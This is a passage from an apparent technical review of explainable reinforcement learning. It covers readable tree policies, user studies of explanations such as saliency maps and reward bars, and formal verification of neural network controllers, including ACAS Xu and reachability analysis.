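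Kohler and colleagues also measured how long a computer takes to prove properties of the small networks. For each environment, they generated 500 random questions about whether any state in one range leads to an action in another range. When the answer was no, the proof took exponentially less time as the networks became faster and smaller. They did not test trees, because trees need different software and the times would not be comparable, so the result does not show that trees are easier to verify than small networks. Random questions may also fail to cover the real dangers, such as a lander pushing itself downwards close to the ground.

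### Does a readable policy perform worse?

Researchers disagree about whether readable policies perform worse. Kohler and colleagues cite a proof that a small oblique tree can solve certain mazes optimally, and earlier work in which linear policies controlled MuJoCo robots. In their tests, policies for lunar landing could be simplified up to a point without performing worse, and only sufficiently simple policies solved Pong. They suggest that a simple policy may generalise better because it can't fit every detail of its training data.

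Some copies score higher than their experts. In one version of lunar landing, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 233, while the network it copied scored 149. But this network was a weak expert, since the task counts as solved at 200. When the experts were strong and the tasks harder, the trees did much worse than the networks, scoring 5,023 against 8,898 for the half-cheetah and 1,815 against 3,917 for a walking robot. The half-cheetah result conflicts with the work on INTERPRETER, which reports matching the network on that robot, even though Ringer and Tokic say they used the same distillation method and allowed far more leaves.

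The evidence so far suggests that readable policies lose little performance on tasks with few features and considerably more on complex movement tasks. But most of these comparisons test copies of a network, and a poor copy doesn't prove that no good readable policy exists. CART chooses each test without looking ahead, so it can miss better trees of the same size.

### When a tree is no easier to read

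Whether a tree is more readable than a network depends on what the reader wants to know. Working out one action takes ten comparisons in a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, and 64 multiplications in a network with eight inputs, two layers of four units and four outputs. But to read the whole policy, the reader must go through 1,023 tests for the tree and only 76 numbers for the network. In the two measurements of Kohler and colleagues, trees also do better on time, but networks can do better on size.

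A reader may learn little from a network even if all of it fits on one page, because its weights affect the output in nearly every state, whereas a test in a decision tree affects only the states that reach it. Neither measurement captures this difference, or whether the features mean anything to the reader.

For agents that see only pixels, the main obstacle is finding features that people can understand. A reader would learn nothing from a test such as "is pixel 3,041 brighter than 0.6?" In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) first use a network to compress the screen into 16 numerical features and then build trees on them. One tree for Ms. Pac-Man begins by testing whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. People can follow the tests to the correct leaf, but they won't learn whether the agent is avoiding a ghost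 or chasing a pellet. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the features lack explicit meaning.

Their results also confirm that high agreement with the network is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. One copy of a Ms. Pac-Man agent chose the same action as the network in 82.9 percent of states but scored poorly. A tree for Road Runner agreed with its network in only 54.7 percent of states but scored higher than the network did.

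INTERPRETER avoids unnamed features by reading object positions from the game's memory. Its programs can refer to "ball" and "enemy", but they can't respond to anything missing from the list of objects they are given. If the list for Seaquest leaves out the oxygen gauge, no program can learn to surface for air. In Ms. Pac-Man, some object detectors treat the walls as background, although the player needs them to navigate the maze. A robot with a camera has no game memory to read, so it would probably need another network to find the objects. People could then read the program, but they would have to trust that network to identify the objects correctly.

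## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A decision tree that fits on one page, or a heat map that correctly shows which pixels influenced an agent, may still not tell people what they need to know. Researchers have to test an explanation on people to find out whether it helps, and most have not. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that only 16 of the 74 papers in an earlier survey of explainable RL (XRL) included a user study.

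An explanation can help in several ways. For the corridor robot, researchers could measure any of these:

| Measure | What the robot's operator has to do |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rate how clear or useful the explanation is |
| Prediction | Say which route the robot will take next |
| Goal identification | Say whether its reward favours speed or safety |
| Fault finding | Work out why it falls more often than expected |
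| Reliance | Leave it alone when it is right and take over when it is wrong |

An operator can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, the explanation "It saves time" is enough to predict the robot's next journey, but not to work out why the robot falls too often.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) compares several such tests. People's predictions of an agent's next action are easy to check in almost any environment, but people can sometimes guess correctly. An agent may also take thousands of actions on the way to its goal, so knowing the next one may not help much. Asking people to identify the goal covers more of the agent's behaviour, but researchers must first train a separate agent for each possible goal.

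### What is this Ms. Pac-Man trying to do?

Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents on different rewards. The first got a point for every dot it ate. The second got a point for every energy pill and every ghost it ate. The third got half a point for each step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for each step, so it learned to lose a life quickly.

The researchers recruited 100 participants online. Each participant saw game screens with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Participants answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

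The explanations were a video clip of the agent in a similar situation during training, a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, a sentence naming its next action, and a saliency map made with SARFA. Participants also gave each kind three ratings from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training clip | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
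| Forecast of rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

With 400 answers, guessing alone would usually produce a score between 21 and 29 percent. Only the clips and the forecasts clearly beat that.

The forecasts helped mostly with one goal. Participants recognised the agent that tried to lose a life 50.5 percent of the time, and they could do so from the minus sign because only that agent had negative rewards. For the other goals they were close to chance. The clips worked for all four goals, with scores from 40.5 percent for eating dots to 69.3 percent for eating energy pills and ghosts. But a clip shows the agent playing, and people can often see its goal from that alone, so the result may reflect the value of watching an agent more than the value of explaining its decisions.

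The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Participants thought they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the clips, though the sentence hardly helped them. The forecasts ranked second for accuracy but received the lowest ratings on all three scales.

Participants also stated how confident they were in each answer. With the clips, their confidence was some guide to accuracy, since 31 percent of the "unconfident" answers and 60 percent of the "very confident" ones were correct. With the sentence about the next action, participants were confident or very confident in 220 of the 400 answers, but only about 28 percent of those were correct.

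A similar gap appears in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), where 28 participants tried to predict a language model's answers to follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent.

### Why saliency maps misled people

For each of the four goals, the most common answer from people who saw a saliency map was wrong. The clearest case was the agent whose goal was to lose a life. In 37 of 100 answers, people said its goal was to eat dots.

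Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map can reveal an agent's goal only if people and the network agree on which features matter for it. If they disagree, people will keep choosing the same wrong goal. A map also shows which features affect the agent's output, but not how. If it highlights the ghosts, for example, the agent could be hunting them, fleeing from them or trying to get caught. A person who would watch ghosts only to avoid them will conclude that the agent wants to survive.

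This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a consistent error is limited. If everybody had guessed, there would still be about a 32 percent chance (0.75⁴) that the right answer was not the most common choice for any of the four goals. A count of 37 out of 100 is harder to attribute to chance, though it is the most striking of the four results. SARFA is meant to explain single moves, and it did help chess players solve puzzles, so the maps may be useful for other tasks even if they fail at this one.

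### When more explanation made predictions worse

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), an earlier laboratory study, tested saliency maps and reward bars, which show how much of each kind of reward the agent expects from each action. The study recruited 124 people at a university, none of whom had taken an AI course. In a simple strategy game, the agent controlled a tank and chose which object to attack. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the target before they saw the agent's choice and the explanation, so an explanation could only help with later predictions. At the end, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

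Only the group with both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. But at three of the decisions, the group with both made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. At one of these, a participant with both kinds of explanation tried to weigh the tank's health, the enemies' health and who was a friend, and predicted wrongly, while a participant with neither correctly expected the agent to attack the weakest enemy.

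The reward bars helped most when the agent behaved unexpectedly. It ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, whereas many participants thought it would defend its allies. The bars also exposed a fault. The agent had sometimes acted at random while learning, so its values predicted heavy penalties for harming allies, even though the trained agent avoided attacking them. Eight participants noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars. About half of all participants saw the bars, so most of those who could have found the fault missed it. People who saw the bars also reported more mental effort than those who saw only the maps.

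Two later experiments, reported in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS, the method that picks important moments from recordings. In one, 127 participants judged what driving agents preferred, such as speed or changing lanes, and in the other, 159 did the same for Pac-Man agents. The bars improved participants' answers in both games, while HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man. Combining the two was no better overall than showing the bars with randomly chosen moments.

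The combination may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants judged this preference correctly 55 percent of the time with bars and important moments, and 44 percent with bars and random moments. Without bars, the figures were 26 and 18 percent. Satisfaction and confidence barely differed between the explanations. The researchers acknowledge that their task may have suited the bars too well, since participants had to compare the quantities the bars display.

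### Finding out why the coffee failed

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to work out why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not find the answer by common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers changed one thing in the robot's surroundings. Participants chose the changed object from one list of four and what had happened to it from another list of four, which gives 16 combinations.

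All participants saw a video and four snapshots. In one group, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the surroundings would have had to look like for the robot to act correctly.

| Change to the surroundings | Correct with images | Correct without images |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Needed object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Needed object blocked | 62.2% | 27.3% |
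| Needed object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The images did not slow people down, and those who saw them reported less mental effort and more satisfaction. This is a large improvement on a task that developers care about, but the experiment made the task easier than real debugging. The researchers had trained the robot in unchanging surroundings, so the images probably showed the scene much as it was before the change. Participants could then find the fault by spotting the difference. One snapshot also showed the moment the robot first went wrong, a moment that a developer would normally have to find.

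Participants who saw the images also reported more trust, even though they had watched the robot go wrong in every scenario. They may have been thinking of the error reports rather than the robot, since one survey item was about being wary of "the tool".

### Knowing when to rely on an agent

More trust in an agent is useful only if the agent deserves it, and a trust rating can't show whether it does. Some researchers still use ratings for this purpose. *ReShap* (2026), for example, describes a study in which people watch clips of an agent and rate their trust in it on a five-point scale.

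Another approach is to record people's decisions before and after they see a system's advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of software that detects attacks on drones, measures whether people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice, and whether people who were right at first resist wrong advice. If an explanation increases switching in both cases, it has made people more likely to follow advice but no better at judging it.

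*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested reliance on an RL agent directly. The 280 participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each of five rounds, the system offered an updated policy that fitted the corrections, and most participants could accept or reject it. The researchers told them that updates could make the agent worse. In a comparison group that received every update automatically, only 65 percent of the updates improved the agent's average score across 18 boards.

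One group compared the old and new policies on the board where they had just given feedback. A second group compared them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. When an update made the agent worse overall, 72.7 percent of the second group's choices were correct, against 42.0 percent of the first group's. The first group was better at recognising improvements on the board where they had given feedback (89.8 against 77.7 percent). Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw.

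At the end, participants could let the agent play a round for them, with a bonus that depended on the score. Among those who had seen the contrasting boards, people who handed over control had better agents than people who kept it. The researchers did not find this difference in the other groups, so these demonstrations seem to have helped people rely on the agent when it was good enough.

However, to find the most revealing board, the system had to score both policies using the true reward. A system that can do this could calculate which policy is better on average without asking anyone. People's judgement matters most when the reward is missing or wrong, and then somebody has to choose the boards another way, perhaps by looking for places where the two policies act differently.

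### Ratings, tasks and computed scores

Ratings sometimes agree with performance. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) explains the behaviour of teams of robots that each act on what they can see locally. In the first study, 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with a new kind of summary and 3.1 with an older kind. Of seven ratings, only the completeness rating rose significantly. In the second study, 21 participants asked when the robots do a task, why they don't, or what they do next. The new answers included conditions that "may" apply, and accuracy and all seven ratings rose.

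Ratings alone would have shown little benefit in the first study and a clear benefit in the second. Gyevnar and Towers therefore argue that researchers should test explanations mainly through tasks with a right answer. They warn that ratings can depend on who answers and how the questions are worded. They would still collect ratings, because these indicate whether people would use an explanation, and because someone with strong false beliefs may be worse off than someone with no explanation.

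They also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, since some decisions are easy to predict without one. In the tank game, at least 75 percent of the participants without explanations predicted the agent's choice correctly at four of the 14 decisions.

The main argument against user studies is that they take time and money. *XRL-Bench* (2024) adds that people tend to favour simple explanations, so relying on their judgement may reward persuasiveness. It proposes measuring fidelity and stability by computer instead. Researchers can repeat such measurements exactly and apply them to thousands of explanations. *XRL-Bench* and *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) call measurements made without people "objective", while Gyevnar and Towers use the word for people's performance on tasks.

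The worry about persuasiveness applies mostly to ratings, because people who believe a persuasive but false explanation will tend to do worse on a task with a known answer. A correct explanation could also put people off an agent that works well for reasons that look strange. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a study of image classification in which implausible explanations led people to underestimate how accurate a system was.

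Computed scores are useful for discarding explanations that misdescribe the agent, but they don't measure whether people understand the rest. SARFA did well in the benchmark by Huber and colleagues, yet people who saw its saliency maps identified the agent's goal no better than chance.

### Who took part

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online, and many spent less than half an hour on the task. Some of the poor results may therefore reflect unfamiliarity. Towers and colleagues report that several participants found the survey or explanations confusing, and say they would now write clearer descriptions and ask more questions about each method.

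An engineer would know the reward function, could spend weeks learning a method and could test a suspicion by running the agent again. Saliency maps might therefore be more useful to engineers, but Atrey and colleagues found that researchers read too much into them despite their expertise.

Few studies have tested explanations with engineers or operators at work. The eight strategy players and four chess grandmasters in earlier experiments were experts at the games but were not responsible for an agent. The test settings are also simple. According to Gajcin and colleagues, earlier researchers had applied counterfactual explanations in RL only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. Gyevnar and Towers consider such environments a necessary first step, but want tests that come closer to real use.

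Reliance may also change over time. Solomon and colleagues measured it only once, after five rounds. An operator may watch an agent act correctly for months before it fails, and none of these experiments ran long enough to show whether people would still be reading the explanations by then.

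## What can be proved about a policy's single decisions?

For a single decision, a computer can sometimes prove how a policy will act on every sensor reading in a given range, including readings the policy has never encountered. The proof requires the network's weights and an exact definition of a bad output, but no explanation of the policy.

In an example from the survey by Marzari and colleagues, a robot's network receives distance readings from a laser scanner and scores three actions: forward, left and right. An obstacle stands directly ahead, so forward must not get the highest score. Because the scanner is noisy, each reading may be off by up to some amount ε. Let X be the set of all readings within ε of the true ones, and Y the set of outputs in which forward scores highest. The network f violates the specification if

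there is an x in X such that f(x) is in Y,

and satisfies it if there is none.

The usual labels for the two answers are easy to misread. "SAT" means that some input satisfies the description of a violation, so the policy fails the check, while "UNSAT" means that no such input exists.

### Solving the constraints exactly

Most of the networks in this field consist of weighted sums and one other operation, the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

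ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. If we fix which of these each ReLU does, the network becomes a linear formula. Standard methods can then quickly find an input in the set X that leads to an output in the set Y, or prove that there is none.

Suppose the robot has a single distance reading x, scaled so that the noise can put it anywhere from 0 to 1. The network computes

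h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(1 − x),

and the score of the safe action minus the score of the unsafe one is h₁ + h₂ − 0.4. The robot acts safely as long as this margin is positive. In this range neither x nor 1 − x is ever negative, so both ReLUs pass on their inputs unchanged. The margin is x + (1 − x) − 0.4 = 0.6 for every x, which proves the decision safe. If the network subtracted 1.2 instead of 0.4, the solver would return a counterexample such as x = 0.5, where the margin is −0.2.

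In a larger network, many ReLUs can go either way within X. With n of them there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to check, which for 300 ReLUs is a number with 91 digits. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), then

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. A network can combine many such conditions, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every puzzle of this kind, and nobody knows a method that is. The result concerns the worst case, and many real networks turn out to be much easier.

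Reluplex avoids checking most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs by putting off the choice between the two states. It extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear constraints, by temporarily allowing a ReLU's output not to match its input. The algorithm repairs these mismatches one by one, and splits the problem into two cases only when it has had to repair the same ReLU several times. After each split, it recalculates the range of values that every other ReLU can receive. In the paper's experiments, it often had to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs.

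### Bounds and splitting

A cheaper approach is to calculate a range for each number in the network, layer by layer. For the robot's network this gives:

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.4 to 1.6 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 1.1 |

The first row is inconclusive because its bound allows a negative margin. The true margin is always 0.6, but the calculation assumes h₁ and h₂ can both be 0 at once, when one rises as the other falls. Halving the range of x reduces this error. The margin is at least 0.1 in both halves, which together cover X, so the second and third rows prove that the margin is positive throughout X.

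The calculated range is an over-approximation, so it contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. If it does not overlap with Y, the decision is safe. If it lies entirely inside Y, every input in X leads to a violation. If it overlaps only partly, the verifier has to split further or stop without an answer. The survey by Marzari and colleagues defines a violation as the second case only. Taken literally, that definition would miss most violations, since one bad input in X is enough.

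A proof needs more pieces when the margin is smaller. In this example, pieces of width w give a lower bound of 0.6 − w. If the true margin were only 0.1, the bound would be 0.1 − w, and the proof would need at least 11 equal pieces to make it positive. For a network with five inputs, cutting each input's range into 11 pieces gives 161,051 boxes.

Modern verifiers therefore use tighter bounds. They bound each ReLU by straight lines instead of constants, so that the bounds still depend on x. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, give the lines for a ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0:

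αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. If z lies between −1 and 1, for example, the upper line is (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 this allows values up to 0.5, although the true value is 0. If z cannot change sign, no such slack is needed. Neither ReLU in the robot's network can change sign, so this method finds the margin of 0.6 without any splitting.

If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can also split on a ReLU, treating z ≥ 0 and z < 0 as separate cases so that the ReLU is exactly linear in each. This helps most with inputs such as images, which have too many pixels for splitting every pixel's range to be practical.

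### When can we believe the verifier?

A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe policy safe, and complete if it always eventually reaches a correct answer. Range calculation without splitting is sound but incomplete, as the first row of the table shows. For ReLU networks, adding splits on the ReLUs and an exact solver for the resulting linear problems makes it complete, but it may take too long to be practical.

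Some tools only look for counterexamples. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) call this falsification. They describe it as a good way to find bugs, but with weaker guarantees than verification.

Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex algorithm is sound and complete, but their proof assumes exact arithmetic. Their program used floating-point numbers, which computers round, because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. The program measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if it grew too large, but the team acknowledges that this does not guarantee soundness.

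Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. A reported counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a reported proof is much harder to check because it usually covers infinitely many inputs. The organisers of an annual contest for these tools therefore include problems with known answers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches are likely to miss. If a tool declares one of these networks safe, it probably has a bug. Another set encodes 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable. A correct answer in the contest earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

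### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The networks that made this field well known belong to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid others. The designers modelled encounters as an MDP and computed the best advice from this model by dynamic programming, rather than learning it by trial and error. This produced a table of more than two gigabytes, which is inconveniently large for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. Most work on readable policies distils in the opposite direction, since here a table whose entries can be looked up was replaced by networks that are hard to interpret.

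Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Unlike the robot's network, it recommends the advisory with the lowest score. Each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude has its own network. Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault between the tested points.

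General-purpose solvers could not handle these networks. Katz and colleagues gave five of them eight simple questions and four hours for each. Two solvers answered none, two answered two and one answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight in between 2 and 93 seconds each. They then checked ten properties of the system itself:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The score for "clear" stays below a limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time |
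| 2. In the same situation, "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| 3. Never "clear" if the other aircraft is close ahead and approaching | 42 | All proved |
| 4. Never "clear" if it is close ahead, flying away but slower | 42 | All proved |
| 5, 6, 9, 10. The right advisory in a specific situation | 1 each | All proved |
| 7. No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | Ran out of time |
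| 8. After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear" if the vertical separation is large | 1 | Violated |

The violation of property 8 was a real fault. The network's output differed from the table it was meant to copy, and the developers planned to retrain it. Copying had introduced the error, as it had with the Pong tree that could miss the ball. The 35 violations of property 2 came from a mistake in the specification and turned out to be acceptable, because the system is designed to favour repeating its previous advisory even when the other aircraft is far away.

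The size of the region X strongly affects how long a proof takes. Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could alter the advisory. For one input, it took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in any of the scaled inputs would alter the advisory. For changes of up to 0.1, the same proof took about four hours.

### Faster tools

In 2017, the 41 successful proofs of property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours each. The 2025 contest used the same ten properties, divided into 186 problems, but allowed only 116 seconds for each problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate straight-line bounds, adjusts their slopes to tighten them, and splits the problem where the bounds remain too loose. NeuralSAT, which came second, combines such bounds with techniques from logic solvers, such as learning from each dead end which combinations of choices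 to avoid.

The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares current tools on ACAS Xu and on RL policies for pole balancing, lunar landing and Dubins Rejoin, an aerospace control task. On ACAS Xu, many tools performed similarly. On the RL policies, methods based on bounds outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties to check grew. The survey highlights α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl for how well they scaled.

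All of these policies are small, fully connected ReLU networks. The contest also includes much larger networks, up to an image classifier with 138 million weights, but some of the questions about that classifier allow only a single pixel to change. Network size is therefore a poor measure of what a tool can handle unless we also know how large the input region was and how many ReLU inputs could change sign within it. Nonlinear functions other than ReLU, such as those in transformers, need their own bounds.

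### How much of the region is unsafe?

A verdict of "violated" may mean that one input in a billion leads to a bad action, or that half do. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these cases by the violation rate, the share of inputs in X for which the network violates the specification.

Their exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether any input in a region violates the specification and whether any input satisfies it. If either answer is no, the inputs in the region all violate the specification or all satisfy it. Otherwise the method cuts the region in half and repeats both checks on each half. Suppose the robot's margin were x − 0.3, so that it acted unsafely for readings below 0.3. After the first cut, at 0.5, the verifier shows that the upper half is safe. After a second cut, at 0.25, it shows that everything below 0.25 is unsafe,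 and after a third, at 0.375, it shows that everything between 0.375 and 0.5 is safe. The violation rate must now be between 25 and 37.5 percent. If readings have a fixed number of decimal places, the process ends with an exact count.

Counting all violations is at least as hard as finding one. For rounded inputs, it is provably #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that ask how many solutions exist. For networks with two inputs and 64 ReLUs, the exact count took between three and four hours. With five inputs, it did not finish within a day.

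They also developed an approximate method based on random splits. For one of the ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2, the method took four hours to establish, with at least 99 percent confidence, that the violation rate was between 2.35 and 5.22 percent. Katz and colleagues had judged these violations acceptable, so this is not a rate of dangerous advice. It equals the chance of a violation in flight only if every input in the region is equally likely.

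### Mapping the region

Knowing where the violations are helps with debugging, because a developer could collect more training data there or have the robot avoid those states. A map of these states is usually a list of polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, such as boxes.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, compared four methods on VCAS, another collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The methods mapped the region where the first of nine advisories had the highest score. The later survey repeats the figures from this comparison but describes the region as unsafe. The computational task is the same either way.

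| Method | Time in seconds | Share of region found | Wrongly included | Number of shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6,352 | 100% | 0% | 131 |
| PREMAP | 12.8 | 90.8% | 0% | 15 |
| ε-ProVe | 0.65 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 122 |
| RF-ProVe | 0.3 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 15 |

The exact method took an hour and three quarters for networks that, according to Zhang and colleagues, have only one hidden layer of 21 neurons. PREMAP uses linear bounds, so every input on its map provably belongs there. The last two methods rely on random samples and may include some wrong inputs. The approximate methods' shares in the third column are estimates from 10,000 samples.

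RF-ProVe, the researchers' new method, trains many small decision trees on labelled inputs. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a box, and the method keeps a box only if n random inputs from it all have the property in question. The reasoning that gave the number of test episodes for the humanoid also gives n. To be 99.9 percent confident that at least 99.5 percent of a box is correct, the method needs

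n = ln 0.001 / ln 0.995 ≈ 1,378.1,

or 1,379 samples. This works for any network, however large, but it leaves room for rare exceptions.

The advantage of sampling grew on harder problems. For the Dubins Rejoin policy, which has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, PREMAP had found 78.7 percent of the region after 656 seconds, using 1,002 shapes. RF-ProVe found 90.1 percent in 66 seconds, using 136 boxes. About 0.3 percent of what it found was wrong.

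A map that lists 90 percent of the safe inputs is still useful, because a developer can treat all other inputs as unsafe, and the missing tenth only makes the robot more cautious than necessary. If the map lists unsafe inputs instead, the robot will go wrong without warning on the tenth that is missing. To block every unsafe input, a developer needs an over-approximation of the unsafe region, which contains all the unsafe inputs and may also contain some safe ones.

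### A turn that comes too late

Even a complete proof about one decision may establish little about safety. Property 3 of ACAS Xu covers aircraft that are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and flying almost straight at each other, one at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more. They will meet in less than a second, and in that time the strongest turn the system can advise, 3 degrees per second, moves the aircraft sideways by less than 30 feet. Passing within 500 feet at the same altitude counts as a near collision. The networks provably advise a turn in this situation, but the near collision happens anyway. To be safe, the aircraft must never get into this position, which depends on the advice it received earlier.

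Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters instead. They made the favourable assumptions that sensors are perfect, that one aircraft follows every advisory at once, and that a second aircraft flies straight at constant speed. Working backwards from collisions one second at a time, they found encounters in which the networks' advice led the aircraft from a safe distance to a collision. The proofs from 2017 are still correct, because each concerns a single output for a given range of inputs and none covers how the aircraft move between advisories.

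## What can be proved about behaviour over many steps?

The aircraft collisions that Bak and Tran found developed over a series of advisories. Risk also accumulates when every decision is the same. If the corridor robot has a 5 percent risk of falling on each trip, its risk of at least one fall over 20 independent trips is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰).

A verifier could prove that the robot's network always chooses the short route, but this would not prove the 5 percent or the 64 percent, because both depend on what happens to the robot after it has chosen. A proof about behaviour over many steps therefore needs both the policy and a model of the environment.

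### Specifications about time

The proof also needs a specification that covers sequences of states. Engineers often write these in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that has to keep visiting two offices, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and go to the break room at least once:

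□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(busy → ¬C) ∧ ◇B.

Here □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", so □◇O₁ requires that, at every moment, the robot will visit the first office again. A finite recording can show that the robot entered the busy conference room, but not that it has stopped visiting an office for good. Signal temporal logic extends this notation to quantities such as speed or distance, allows deadlines, and measures by how much a run meets or misses the requirement.

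To check a formula like this, a computer can translate it into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how much of the task the robot has done. The automaton for visiting the two offices has three states, and the computer must consider each one combined with every state of the building. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined system can be exponentially larger than the original.

### Pushing a set of states forward

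The simplest specifications require the agent to stay out of unsafe states for n steps. Reachability analysis checks this for all starting states at once. It begins with the set S₀ of possible starting states and repeatedly calculates

Sᵢ₊₁ = {f(s, π(s)) : s in Sᵢ},

where π(s) is the policy's action in state s and f gives the next state. If none of the sets up to Sₙ contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for n steps.

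The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so verifiers use over-approximations, whose errors can grow from step to step. Suppose the corridor has edges at −2 and 2, and the robot corrects half of its offset x from the middle at each step, so its next offset is x − 0.5x. If it starts between −1 and 1, it is between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step and keeps getting closer to the middle. But a verifier that calculates separate ranges for the offset and the correction gets −1.5 to 1.5 after one step and −2.25 to 2.25 after two, so it cannot rule out a fall. A verifier that keeps the formula can simplify it to 0.5x and get the exact range.

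Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, use this idea for neural controllers. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, puts linear bounds on both the network and the physics, so it can carry formulas from one step to the next. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the set of states, sometimes in the middle of a run, or splits on a unit of the network. They tested it on 12 standard problems, eight of which had specifications that hold. CLIPPER proved six of these eight:

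| Problem | State variables | Steps | Seconds to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.7 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Inconclusive |

None of the five rival tools proved either of the last two. The over-approximated sets are too large to show whether the controllers are safe. The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. CLIPPER reports each set as a box, which fits badly when the set rotates, as it does when a vehicle turns. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA, a rival tool that uses more flexible shapes, was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems. These proofs all treat time as a series of fixed steps, so they don't cover what a real vehicle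 does between steps.

### Retraining from the states that fail

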